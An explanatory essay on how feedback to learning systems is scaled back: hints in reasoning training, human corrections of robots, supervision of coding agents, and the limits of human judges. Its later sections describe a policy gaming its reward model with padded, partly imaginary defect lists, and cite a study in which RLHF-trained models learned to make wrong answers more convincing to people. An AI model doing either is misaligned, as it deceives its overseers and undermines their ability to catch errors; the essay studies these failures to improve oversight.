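R-Zero has no answer key and treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so the challenger can earn the full reward for a badly worded question that confuses the solver. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent*, which trains a model to use tools on images, argues that the solver's confusion doesn't show whether a question would teach it to use those tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model sets and solves its own tasks, and earns a reward for setting tasks it can learn from. An outside environment validates the tasks, so people don't write the problems or grade the answers.

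### Hints that trainers later withdraw

Filtering discards the problems a model can't solve, and there may be many. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard training set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. A hint can bring such a problem into what Vygotsky would have called the model's zone of proximal development.

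Suppose a solution has two steps, and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If the prompt supplies the first step, the model will succeed about once in 100 attempts, and success is then frequent enough for it to learn from.

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to problems with a pass rate close to zero. They put the first half of a written solution into the prompt and trained the model until it stopped improving, then cut the hint to the first quarter and trained it again. The model's average score on five mathematics tests, taken without hints, rose from 53.1 to 63.3.

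Much of that gain would probably have come without hints. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same starting model averaged 60.4 on the same tests after 2,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning and 61.1 after 1,100 steps of Li and colleagues' method. The hints seem mainly to have saved training time.

Qu and colleagues tried mixing easier problems into the training instead of giving hints. The model solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards. Mordig and colleagues' models did progress from easy problems to harder ones, but the puzzles they trained on all followed the same few rules, while competition problems may have little in common.

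Adding hints to the training problems worked better. The model trained on both the original problems and versions that included the opening of a human-written solution, but it was not trained to copy these openings. On competition tests without hints, it solved up to 58% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 48% before training. Learning to finish a partial solution apparently helps even without the hint, because the model then only has to reach a similar point by itself.

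These methods do not wait for the learner to show that it is ready for less help. Qu and colleagues used versions with and without hints side by side. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) comes closer to fading, since it removes the pieces of a hint one at a time, starting with the least valuable. But it removes each piece after a set number of attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

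Zhang and colleagues made the fading contingent. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating an object and putting it away. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, acted as its teacher. After every ten training steps, they did the following:

1. The teacher looked at success rates for each type of task and read some of the student's attempts.
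2. It wrote, revised or removed advice for that type of task, such as a reminder to find the second object.
3. The student tried a separate set of tasks without advice, with the current advice and with the proposed advice.
4. The teacher used the results to decide which advice to keep and how often to show it. Its instructions told it to start withdrawing advice once the student succeeded more than half the time without it.

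For each type of task, the student saw the advice in at most half of its training groups, so it always had some practice without it. The table gives success rates in a final test without advice.

| Help during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Advice revised and faded | 93.9% |
| Advice revised but shown every time | 86.0% |
| Advice revised without trying it on the student first | 79.8% |
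| Fixed advice from another project | 78.6% |

A student that always had help therefore did no better than one that never had any. This is strong evidence that a network can come to depend on help in its prompt. The result for fixed advice is less informative because that advice was written for a different model.

A fairer comparison started from copies of the same student, saved at several points between steps 20 and 80. Each copy trained for 20 more steps with the teacher's updated advice, its previous advice or no advice. The copies with updated advice did best every time.

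The teacher first gave detailed procedures and showed them more often, then withdrew nearly all of them as the student improved. Later it added short reminders about the remaining mistakes and showed them more often for the hardest type of task. When Zhang and colleagues used their method for mathematics, the average share of the solution in the prompt rose from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps, then fell to 26.7%. The gain in mathematics was smaller, with an average score of 70.1 on one set of tests, compared with 68.7 for ordinary training.

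### Tasks that are hard for the judge

Difficulty can also mean how hard it is for an editor to judge the model's work. A 300-page inquiry may be too hard for the model to summarise, yet the editor can see at once that its summary leaves out a bridge collapse. A two-page memo is easy for the model to summarise, but the editor may struggle to choose between two good summaries of it.

The clearest evidence on this comes from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters controlled how much the bars differed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) calculates that a choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. If the same holds for summaries, the reward model can't learn from a single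 choice whether the rejected summary omitted a cracked bearing or misplaced a comma. Recording how long the editor took to choose might help a little, though judging angles is much simpler than judging prose.

Studies of written answers also find close comparisons less reliable. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agreed less about systems of similar quality than about clearly different ones. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) attributed low agreement partly to answers that were too similar and partly to some judges' limited competence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, this gap could be due to chance.

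Experts also have trouble judging between answers of similar quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written to three standards: excellent, good and intermediate. The differences were deliberately subtle. The lawyers picked the document of the higher standard 66.9% of the time, and Yang and colleagues estimate that document length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. When lawyers scored each document against a detailed checklist, the better one got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and each judgment took more than twice as long. So when answers are close, comparisons may still be better feedback than checklist scores, though they are far from reliable.

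Close comparisons can also make training worse. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) replaced a growing share of the clear comparisons in a simulated dataset with near ties, and the learned reward became less accurate. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained models by DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs and got the best results from pairs with the widest gap in quality, as scored by an AI judge. But it argues that close pairs are useful if the training method treats them differently. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) looks instead at how difficult comparisons are for the learner. It finds that comparisons too difficult for a model can make it worse, but that larger models can benefit from harder ones.

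These limits affect how far the pass-rate results apply to human feedback. An automatic checker for mathematics is nearly always right, but a human editor is less reliable. Suppose the editor marks summaries pass or fail and is wrong 5% of the time. If half of the summaries truly pass, about 10% of the differences she sees between two summaries are errors, and this rises to about half if 95% truly pass. Dynamic sampling would then do harm, because it would keep asking for marks on mastered tasks until she failed a good summary by mistake.

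Scores and comparisons waste less feedback than pass-or-fail marks, since two passing summaries can still differ in quality. Bae and colleagues extend their argument to scores by replacing the pass rate with the variation in scores. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so eight summaries that a reward model scores between 7.01 and 7.03 produce updates as large as eight that it scores between 2 and 9. On an easy task, the policy may therefore be learning from noise in the reward model.

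The amount of marking is another obstacle. Bae and colleagues' program marked 16 attempts at each problem just to decide whether to use it. An editor can't read 16 summaries of an inquiry for that purpose, but an AI judge could roughly estimate each task's difficulty and leave her the tasks on which the summaries differ most.

Hints probably carry over better, because she has to prepare them only once. After she marks the important chapters in the inquiries that the model always gets wrong, she needs to judge only enough attempts at unmarked copies to see when the model can succeed without the marks.

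Giving a strong model harder tasks may also make its outputs easier for a rater to compare, because the differences between them can be larger. Two summaries of a memo may both be fine, while only one of two summaries of an inquiry report may mention a cracked bearing. But unless someone has marked the relevant chapter, the rater may have to read 300 pages to discover the omission.

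## Corrections and interventions by people at work with robots and software agents

Someone watching a robot push a plug against the edge of a socket can easily see the mistake, take the controls and guide the plug in. Corrections like this are now a common part of robot training, and people who work with software agents make similar ones when they interrupt a program that is editing the wrong file. Because people step in only when they see a need, this kind of feedback tends to become less frequent as the learner improves, without anyone planning it.

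### Why copying a good teacher isn't enough

The simplest way to train a robot is to record a person doing the task and have a policy copy her actions. But the recordings show only the situations that a competent person gets into. If she always holds a plug straight, no recording shows what to do with a tilted one. When the robot eventually tilts the plug slightly, it is in an unfamiliar situation and more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the recordings.

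Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copied policy departs from the teacher's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the teacher visits. The policy's total cost can then exceed the teacher's by as much as

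$$T^2\varepsilon$$

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this is 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out failure at every step. For a more concrete figure, assume that every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. The chance that the robot has made no mistake by step $t$ is $0.99^t$, so the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}(1-0.99^t)\approx 37$$

If mistakes had no after-effects, the number of wrong steps would be 1. The same calculation gives 0.53 for a 10-step task and 1.97 for a 20-step task, so doubling the length of a short task almost quadruples the number.

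More demonstrations would lower $\varepsilon$, but they still wouldn't contain the tilted plug. Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the teacher's advice in the situations the learner reaches:

1. The teacher does the task, and a policy learns to copy her.
2. The policy attempts the task. For each situation it reaches, the teacher gives the action she would have taken.
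3. The researchers add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

After enough rounds, one of these policies exceeds the teacher's cost by at most

$$uT\varepsilon$$

plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error rate that any one policy could achieve across the situations from all the rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If $u$ is 1, a 1% error rate over 100 steps gives 1 instead of 100, leaving aside the constant. If $u$ is 5, it gives 5.

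The improvement depends on mistakes being repairable. A competent person can straighten a tilted plug in a few steps, but nobody can repair a glass that the robot has dropped. When mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for copying. A 1% error rate may also be harder to achieve with DAgger, because the learner encounters more varied situations than the teacher does.

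DAgger has the option of fading out the teacher's control. The first policies make mistakes that lead to situations a better policy would never reach, so the teacher can control some of the steps in early rounds. The proof requires her average share of control to shrink towards zero over the rounds. In practice, it often worked best for her to control the whole first round and nothing afterwards. Only her control fades, and she still has to say in every round what she would have done in each situation.

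### Deciding when to step in

Few people could name the right movement at every moment while a robot is moving differently, so HG-DAgger, a later version of DAgger, lets the person watch and take over when she chooses. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people choose to take over. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm learning three tasks, and the researchers trained a separate reference model to estimate how promising each situation was.

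People stepped in when the robot had made no progress for a while or had lost ground. Many simulations assume that people react to a bad action, but by the reference model's estimates, the robot's actions were about as good just before people stepped in as at other times. The researchers used this finding to write a rule for simulated supervisors, which compares the estimated value of the robot's current situation with the value a fixed number of steps earlier. If the gain is below a threshold, the supervisor is likely to step in; otherwise she does so only occasionally.

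When the researchers used this rule to compare six training methods, the methods ranked in the same order as they did with real people. The test was small, with only six methods and a handful of participants, but the result agrees with the robot game, where teachers returned to fuller explanations when the learner struggled.

The robot can also ask for help itself, for instance when its policy is uncertain. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions a method that does this with diffusion policies, a common type of robot controller. ThriftyDAgger has the robot ask when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. These rules save the person from watching constantly, but they fail when the robot is confidently wrong.

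Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, base the request on progress instead. Their system estimates the value $V$ of the robot's situation, from 0 to 1, and calculates a risk score:

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i\,(g-\Delta V_{t-i})$$

where $\Delta V$ is the gain in value at each of the last $K$ steps, $g$ is the gain expected per step, and $\gamma$ gives older steps less weight. Suppose the system expects a gain of 0.02 per step and the robot has been stuck for five steps. Ignoring $\gamma$, the score is 0.06 if the robot is stuck at a value of 0.4, but only 0.01 at 0.9. Brief pauses near the end are normal, since a robot may need to feel for the socket, but a robot that is truly stuck there will also wait longer for help.

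If an operator can spare only 5% of the robot's working time, a firm can set a budget for her help. The robot could then set its threshold so that it refers only the 5% of situations it is least sure about. The cube-grasping experiment similarly capped the total number of requests. But with a fixed share, the robot keeps asking at the same rate even as it improves, because it is always less sure about some situations than others. The firm has to lower the budget itself, using other evidence that the robot has improved.

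### Demonstrations, corrections and rewards together

DAgger and HG-DAgger train the robot to copy the corrections, so it can't easily become better than the person who gives them. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, uses reinforcement learning instead. The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then practises while a person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck. A small network uses camera images to classify each attempt as a success or failure.

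After one to two and a half hours of reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in every test on nearly all the tasks, which included fitting computer parts and assembling a shelf. Policies that only copied people had an average success rate of 49.7%, although for most tasks they were trained on about as many demonstrations and corrections as the reinforcement learners. They were also slower, averaging 9.6 seconds per task compared with 5.4 for the reinforcement learners.

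Tests on two of the tasks separate the ingredients. The table gives success rates.

| Training | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
| Copying demonstrations and corrections | 29% | 41% |
| Rewards, 20–30 demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% |

Ten times as many demonstrations did not make up for the missing corrections. But the benefit of corrections depended on the task. A robot that had to flip an object in a pan reached 100% success with demonstrations and rewards alone.

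Early in training, the supervisors took over for long periods to show the robot how to complete the task from various positions. Later, they took over briefly to fix particular mistakes. By the end, the share of steps under human control had fallen to zero, whereas it did not fall consistently with the policies that only copied. Luo and colleagues also advise against repeatedly guiding the robot all the way to success early in training, because the algorithm then overestimates how good the robot's situations are.

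HIL-SERL has done less well in other laboratories. Deng and colleagues trained it on five tasks and measured 81% success, with a person controlling 34.3% of all steps during training. That level of human control is closer to the original result than it looks, because a rate that falls steadily from 70% to zero averages 35%. Adding their automatic trigger cut human control to 14.6% and raised success to 88%. With 20 tests per task, the seven-point gain could easily be chance, but the saving in human work is substantial.

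That saving came from using a second policy, trained on earlier recoveries, to steer the robot back to a promising position when the risk score rises. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a scheduler to choose among the robot's own policy, a controller that follows a recorded demonstration, and a program built for the task.

| Method | Success | Human intervention rate |
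|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL (automatic recovery from one demonstration) | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Good automatic helpers can hide how little the robot has learned, so the system withdraws them at intervals and tests the robot without them. The robot passes if it covers enough of the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The system uses contingent fading, in which several passes in a row lengthen the next unaided period, while straying too far or a safety stop shortens it.

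### Corrections against more demonstrations

Luo and colleagues gave their robots corrections in addition to demonstrations. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a trainer who already has demonstrations should next collect more of them or collect corrections. They trained a policy for a two-armed robot with human-like hands on 20 hours of demonstrations, then trained copies of it on one more hour of data. Some copies got new demonstrations, and others got the same amount of training on recordings in which a person corrected the robot's attempts.

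The new demonstrations helped only slightly and inconsistently. Across three long tasks, such as taking an assembly apart with an electric drill, scores averaged 19% higher with corrections than with further demonstrations. Each policy had only ten test runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the theory behind DAgger predicts a gain for a policy that already copies well.

Nudging the robot's movements generally gave better results than taking over completely, perhaps because the recordings stayed closer to what the robot would do by itself. When a person does take over, the robot's hand may drop whatever it is holding if it jumps to match the operator's. Li and colleagues' interface reduced this jump by 99.8% by copying only how the operator's fingers move after she takes control.

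People's corrections can still be poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their participants' corrections were worse than demonstrations from similar people, and that by the end of training the robot usually had a better action available than the one the person chose. This was partly because the person and the robot approached the task differently. If the robot has learned to grasp a part from the left, for example, a person who corrects it from the right gives it a second method it doesn't need. *ROVE* (2026) also treats corrections of humanoid robots as varying in quality.

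Teegavarapu and colleagues' method uses a correction mainly as a suggestion to explore. It gives a small bonus to actions the person took, but leaves that bonus out when it calculates the value of earlier situations. Otherwise the robot would learn that getting into trouble is worthwhile because a rescue follows. As people step in less, the bonus applies to a smaller share of the data, so its influence fades without a schedule. In tests on real robots, success rates were 10 to 50% higher than with competing methods. The robot succeeded half the time on a two-armed task that involved putting a bottle into the side pocket of a bag, while the best competing method never succeeded.

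### Where corrections stop being enough

The company Physical Intelligence combined all these kinds of feedback in a much larger model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Their method, RECAP, starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and continues as follows:

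1. The robot attempts a task such as folding laundry. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and an operator may step in to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The researchers use its predictions to calculate each action's advantage, the same quantity as in marking for improvement, and label the action positive or negative. They always label human corrections positive.
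4. The policy trains on all the data with these labels as part of its input. Afterwards, the researchers give it the "positive" label so that it produces the better kind of action.

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice with this method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For assembling cardboard boxes, the researchers collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. By the end, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time at folding the boxes and at labelling them.

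Amin and colleagues don't think corrections alone could have done this. A human taking over disrupts the task, even experts do it inconsistently, and an operator can't easily make a robot slightly faster by taking over. They use corrections for large mistakes and let the robot refine the details through practice. In two laundry experiments, the robot improved without any corrections. Its success rate passed 90% on T-shirts and shorts after one round, and reached 97% in a test where it had to stop folding shirts with the collar face down.

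This suggests that a trainer should give demonstrations first, corrections once the robot can attempt the task, and success or failure labels once it mostly succeeds. The box experiment doesn't test that order, because the share of corrected attempts was the same in both rounds and no comparison group trained without corrections. Labelling every correction positive is also questionable, because participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study often chose inferior actions. How the algorithm uses the data may matter as much as what people provide. *SimPT* (2026) refined RECAP and raised a real robot's success at plugging in a network cable from 72% to 96% across 25 scenarios.

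### What a falling intervention rate can mean

The intervention rate takes no extra work to record, but it is an imperfect measure of a robot's skill because it also depends on the supervisor. If a robot gets into trouble in 20% of its attempts, and its supervisor notices and acts nine times out of ten, the supervisor will step in to help in only 18% of attempts.

| | Attempts with trouble | Trouble the supervisor acts on | Intervention rate | Trouble nobody corrects |
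|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 90% | 18% | 2% |
| The robot has improved | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| The supervisor has stopped watching closely | 20% | 45% | 9% | 11% |

The intervention rate has halved in both later rows, but in the last one uncorrected failures have risen more than fivefold. Easier conditions would look just like improvement in the policy. If someone starts laying out the cables neatly before each attempt, the rate of trouble may fall to 10% although the policy hasn't changed, and return to its earlier level when the cables are in a heap again.

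Two experiments illustrate how loosely the intervention rate follows a robot's skill. Deng et al. and Lin et al., at the same university, both used HIL-SERL to train the same type of robot arm to wipe a whiteboard. Both robots reached 85% success, but people controlled 30.5% of the steps in one experiment, while the other reports an intervention rate of 63.1%. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but no one could have predicted from those rates alone that the robots would perform equally well.

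Corrections also inflate the success rate that researchers see during training, because a rescued attempt counts as a success. Luo and colleagues suspect this happened with their copying policies. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the policy without help under fixed conditions, as Lin and colleagues did in their unaided periods and *ReF-HIL* (2026) did with its final policies. To check the supervisor, the firm can have a second person review a random sample of attempts in which she did not intervene. If many of those attempts failed, the intervention rate fell at least partly because she was paying less attention.

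### Edits to a model's answers

A user who rewrites a sentence in a chatbot's draft gives the same kind of feedback as an operator who straightens a plug or a parent who reformulates a child's sentence. Errors can compound in writing too, because a language model generates each word based on the ones it has already written. If the summariser names the wrong bridge in its first sentence, it may then report that bridge's bearings.

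Developers can treat an edited text as a demonstration, or pair it with the original draft as a comparison in which the edited version is marked as better. The small student model that learned from a teacher's rewritten telephone replies trained on such pairs. Developers could also have a program infer the rule behind the edit, such as "say which span the damage is on", and add it to later prompts.

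An edit can carry far more information than a choice between two summaries, which carries at most one bit. In a summary of 20 sentences, showing which sentence is wrong can carry $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, and the new wording adds more. But if the editor could make ten comparisons in the time one edit takes, the learner might learn as much per hour from comparisons.

Whether edits or comparisons work better probably depends on how good the model is. If a weak model's draft gets nearly everything wrong, the editor has to replace it, and her edit becomes a demonstration. Comparing two such drafts would teach the model even less. Edits should be most useful when the model gets most of the summary right but leaves out one detail, such as a cracked bearing. The edit then changes only one sentence, which clearly shows the model what to fix. In a comparison of two separate drafts, the bearing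 would be one difference among many.

Once the model writes better than the editor, her changes may be matters of taste, or may make the summary worse. Some of the robots ended up with better actions than their supervisors, so the firm shouldn't assume that every correction is an improvement. She may still be able to pick the better of two summaries, which makes comparisons more attractive. To check whether the model has reached this point, the firm could show a second editor drafts and their edited versions without saying which is which. If he prefers the draft half the time, her edits no longer teach the model to write better.

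The robot experiments support only part of this argument. They compared corrections with demonstrations, mostly at one level of skill, and didn't test feedback in which people compare whole attempts. A direct test would use copies of a model from several stages of training, with people spending the same number of hours editing the outputs of some copies as comparing the outputs of others.

Edits that users make in their ordinary work are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Someone may change a correct sentence because a particular client dislikes the word "defect". A user may leave a draft unchanged because it is excellent or because they are in a hurry. A falling number of edits is therefore as ambiguous as a falling intervention rate.

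### How experienced users supervise software agents

Software agents run programs, change files and send messages as well as drafting text, so their mistakes can have consequences before anyone corrects them. The largest body of evidence on how people supervise these agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something goes wrong.

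Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for fairly new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when necessary.

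The data fit this account, but the change is partial. Experienced users still approved at least some actions in a large share of their sessions. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. People who reach 750 sessions are heavy users, who may have differed from the others all along. Anthropic adds that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. If their turns last longer, there are also more chances to interrupt each one.

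A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To learn how many mistakes users miss, researchers would need to check the work that users did not interrupt.

The agent's questions are another form of oversight, like those of a robot that asks when it is uncertain. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

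Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Inattention is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since success rose at the same time. But the agent, its users and their tasks all changed during those months, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

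Across Anthropic's wider customer base, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Under a rule that gives more help on harder tasks, people would be more involved in the complex ones, unless they made up for lower involvement by checking the finished work more carefully.

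Supervisors also differ in how well they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A model rated each user's knowledge of the task from the transcript. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert even if he had never written a program.

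| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Agent's output per instruction | about 600 words | about 3,200 words |
| Sessions in trouble that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |

Experts therefore gave fewer instructions for the same amount of work and were better at rescuing a session that had gone wrong. Users with intermediate knowledge already had most of the advantage in overall success. The expertise ratings may exaggerate the effect, because they come from the same transcripts as the judgments of success, and a user whose session goes badly may look less expert. Even so, a firm that wants to check an agent less often should consider who will be checking it as well as how good it is.

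Most of this supervision improves the task at hand but not the agent, whose parameters don't change during a session. An interruption becomes training feedback only if the agent's developer later trains on it. When a programmer gives fewer corrections because she writes clearer instructions, she has become a better supervisor while the agent has stayed the same.

Coding agents are also unusually easy to supervise by watching and interrupting, because users can test the program before they release it. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving each step to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. The editor of the bridge reports, who works in such a field, can watch the summariser write every sentence and not notice that it has left out the cracked bearing, because the bearing is on a page that neither of them has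 mentioned.

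## When people can no longer judge the learner's work reliably

Advice to gradually reduce feedback assumes that the teacher can tell good work from bad and will notice when the learner has mastered the task. This is usually true with a beginner, whose mistakes are obvious. A capable model's mistakes are harder to see, partly because training on human judgments removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.

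### How a policy exploits its reward model

A reward model learns from a limited number of human choices, so some of its scores are wrong. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those whose scores are too high. With the bridge summaries, this could happen as follows:

1. In the first comparisons, the editor prefers summaries that list more defects, because they cover the report more thoroughly.
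2. The reward model learns to add to the score for each defect listed.
3. The policy sometimes pads its list with trivial or doubtful defects. These summaries score well, so training makes padding more common.
4. Eventually the policy lists thirty defects, some of them imaginary, with the cracked bearing at number 19. The editor would reject this summary, but nobody has asked her to compare one like it, and its score is the highest so far.

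Some waste of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a score is the true quality of a summary plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If the policy finds a summary that scores 4 points above average, the best guess is that 2 of those points are quality and 2 are error. Quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. It starts to fall if the changes that raise the score further also make the summary worse, as with the list of defects.

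Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised a policy against those models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose with the square root of the distance (measured as a KL divergence, $K$) and later fell, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

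DPO has no separate reward model, but this doesn't solve the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that methods of this type follow the same curve:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{K}$$

Here $R$ is the true gain, which Rafailov and colleagues estimated by having GPT-4 compare answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gain peaks at $d\approx 2.7$ and falls back to zero at $d\approx 7.4$. They also tried correcting for length, the bias that affected the Reddit summaries. The correction did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias is not enough.

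### How far a fixed set of judgments can take a policy

A trainer might hope to prevent exploitation by collecting more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues worked out how much this can help. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread in true quality among possible answers, and $p$ the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

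The two quantities inside the brackets limit the gain for different reasons. A policy that can move only a distance $K$ from its starting point can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. The best answer improves slowly as the set grows. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9.

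The formula implies that with ten times as many comparisons, the policy can move only $\log 10$, or about 2.3, units of $K$ further before it is mostly optimising the reward model's errors. In the simplest form of the law, the limit grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises it by about 15%, and the next tenfold increase raises it by about 12%.

To test this, the researchers had a reward model with 70 billion parameters make between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained much smaller reward models on them. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true quality reached this way followed the predicted curve closely, though for the smallest model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The researchers did not train a policy, so the experiment doesn't cover the instabilities of training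 one.

The formula assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing which answers will matter later, as when a trainer collects one large batch at the start. A trainer who keeps asking for feedback on the current policy's output does know which answers matter, so the formula is not an argument against on-policy feedback. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

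They also added random mistakes to the comparisons, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and the curve kept roughly the same shape. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, so an editor who is sometimes careless may do less lasting damage than a careful one who is always fooled by the same thing. In all these experiments, though, the gold model was right by definition, however good the answers became, whereas human judges can get worse as the model they are judging improves.

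### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's work before and after training. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the correct answers, but the judges did not. For the first task, 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer. For the second, 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

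For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

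| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. A trainer who planned to give less feedback as approval rose would have cut back here, with almost no improvement to justify it. In the first column, people were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than a coin toss.

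The last row shows that approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Even if people had accepted every correct answer, their approval would have multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only $1/0.41$, or 2.4, before training and $1/0.651$, or 1.5, after training with the specific reward. The acceptance rates for wrong answers come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain why they rose.

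Less effort by the judges can't explain it either. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Most judges got worse individually, including 90% of the programmers. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and seemed better supported, and its wrong programs were harder to read. The fault lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself, because when the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its errors misled people far less often.

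These were small models, with seven billion parameters each, and the time limits were tight. Three minutes isn't enough to read the whole passage. A judge with an afternoon would do better, but an editor who has to check a summary of a 300-page inquiry and a dozen other summaries is in much the same position as these readers.

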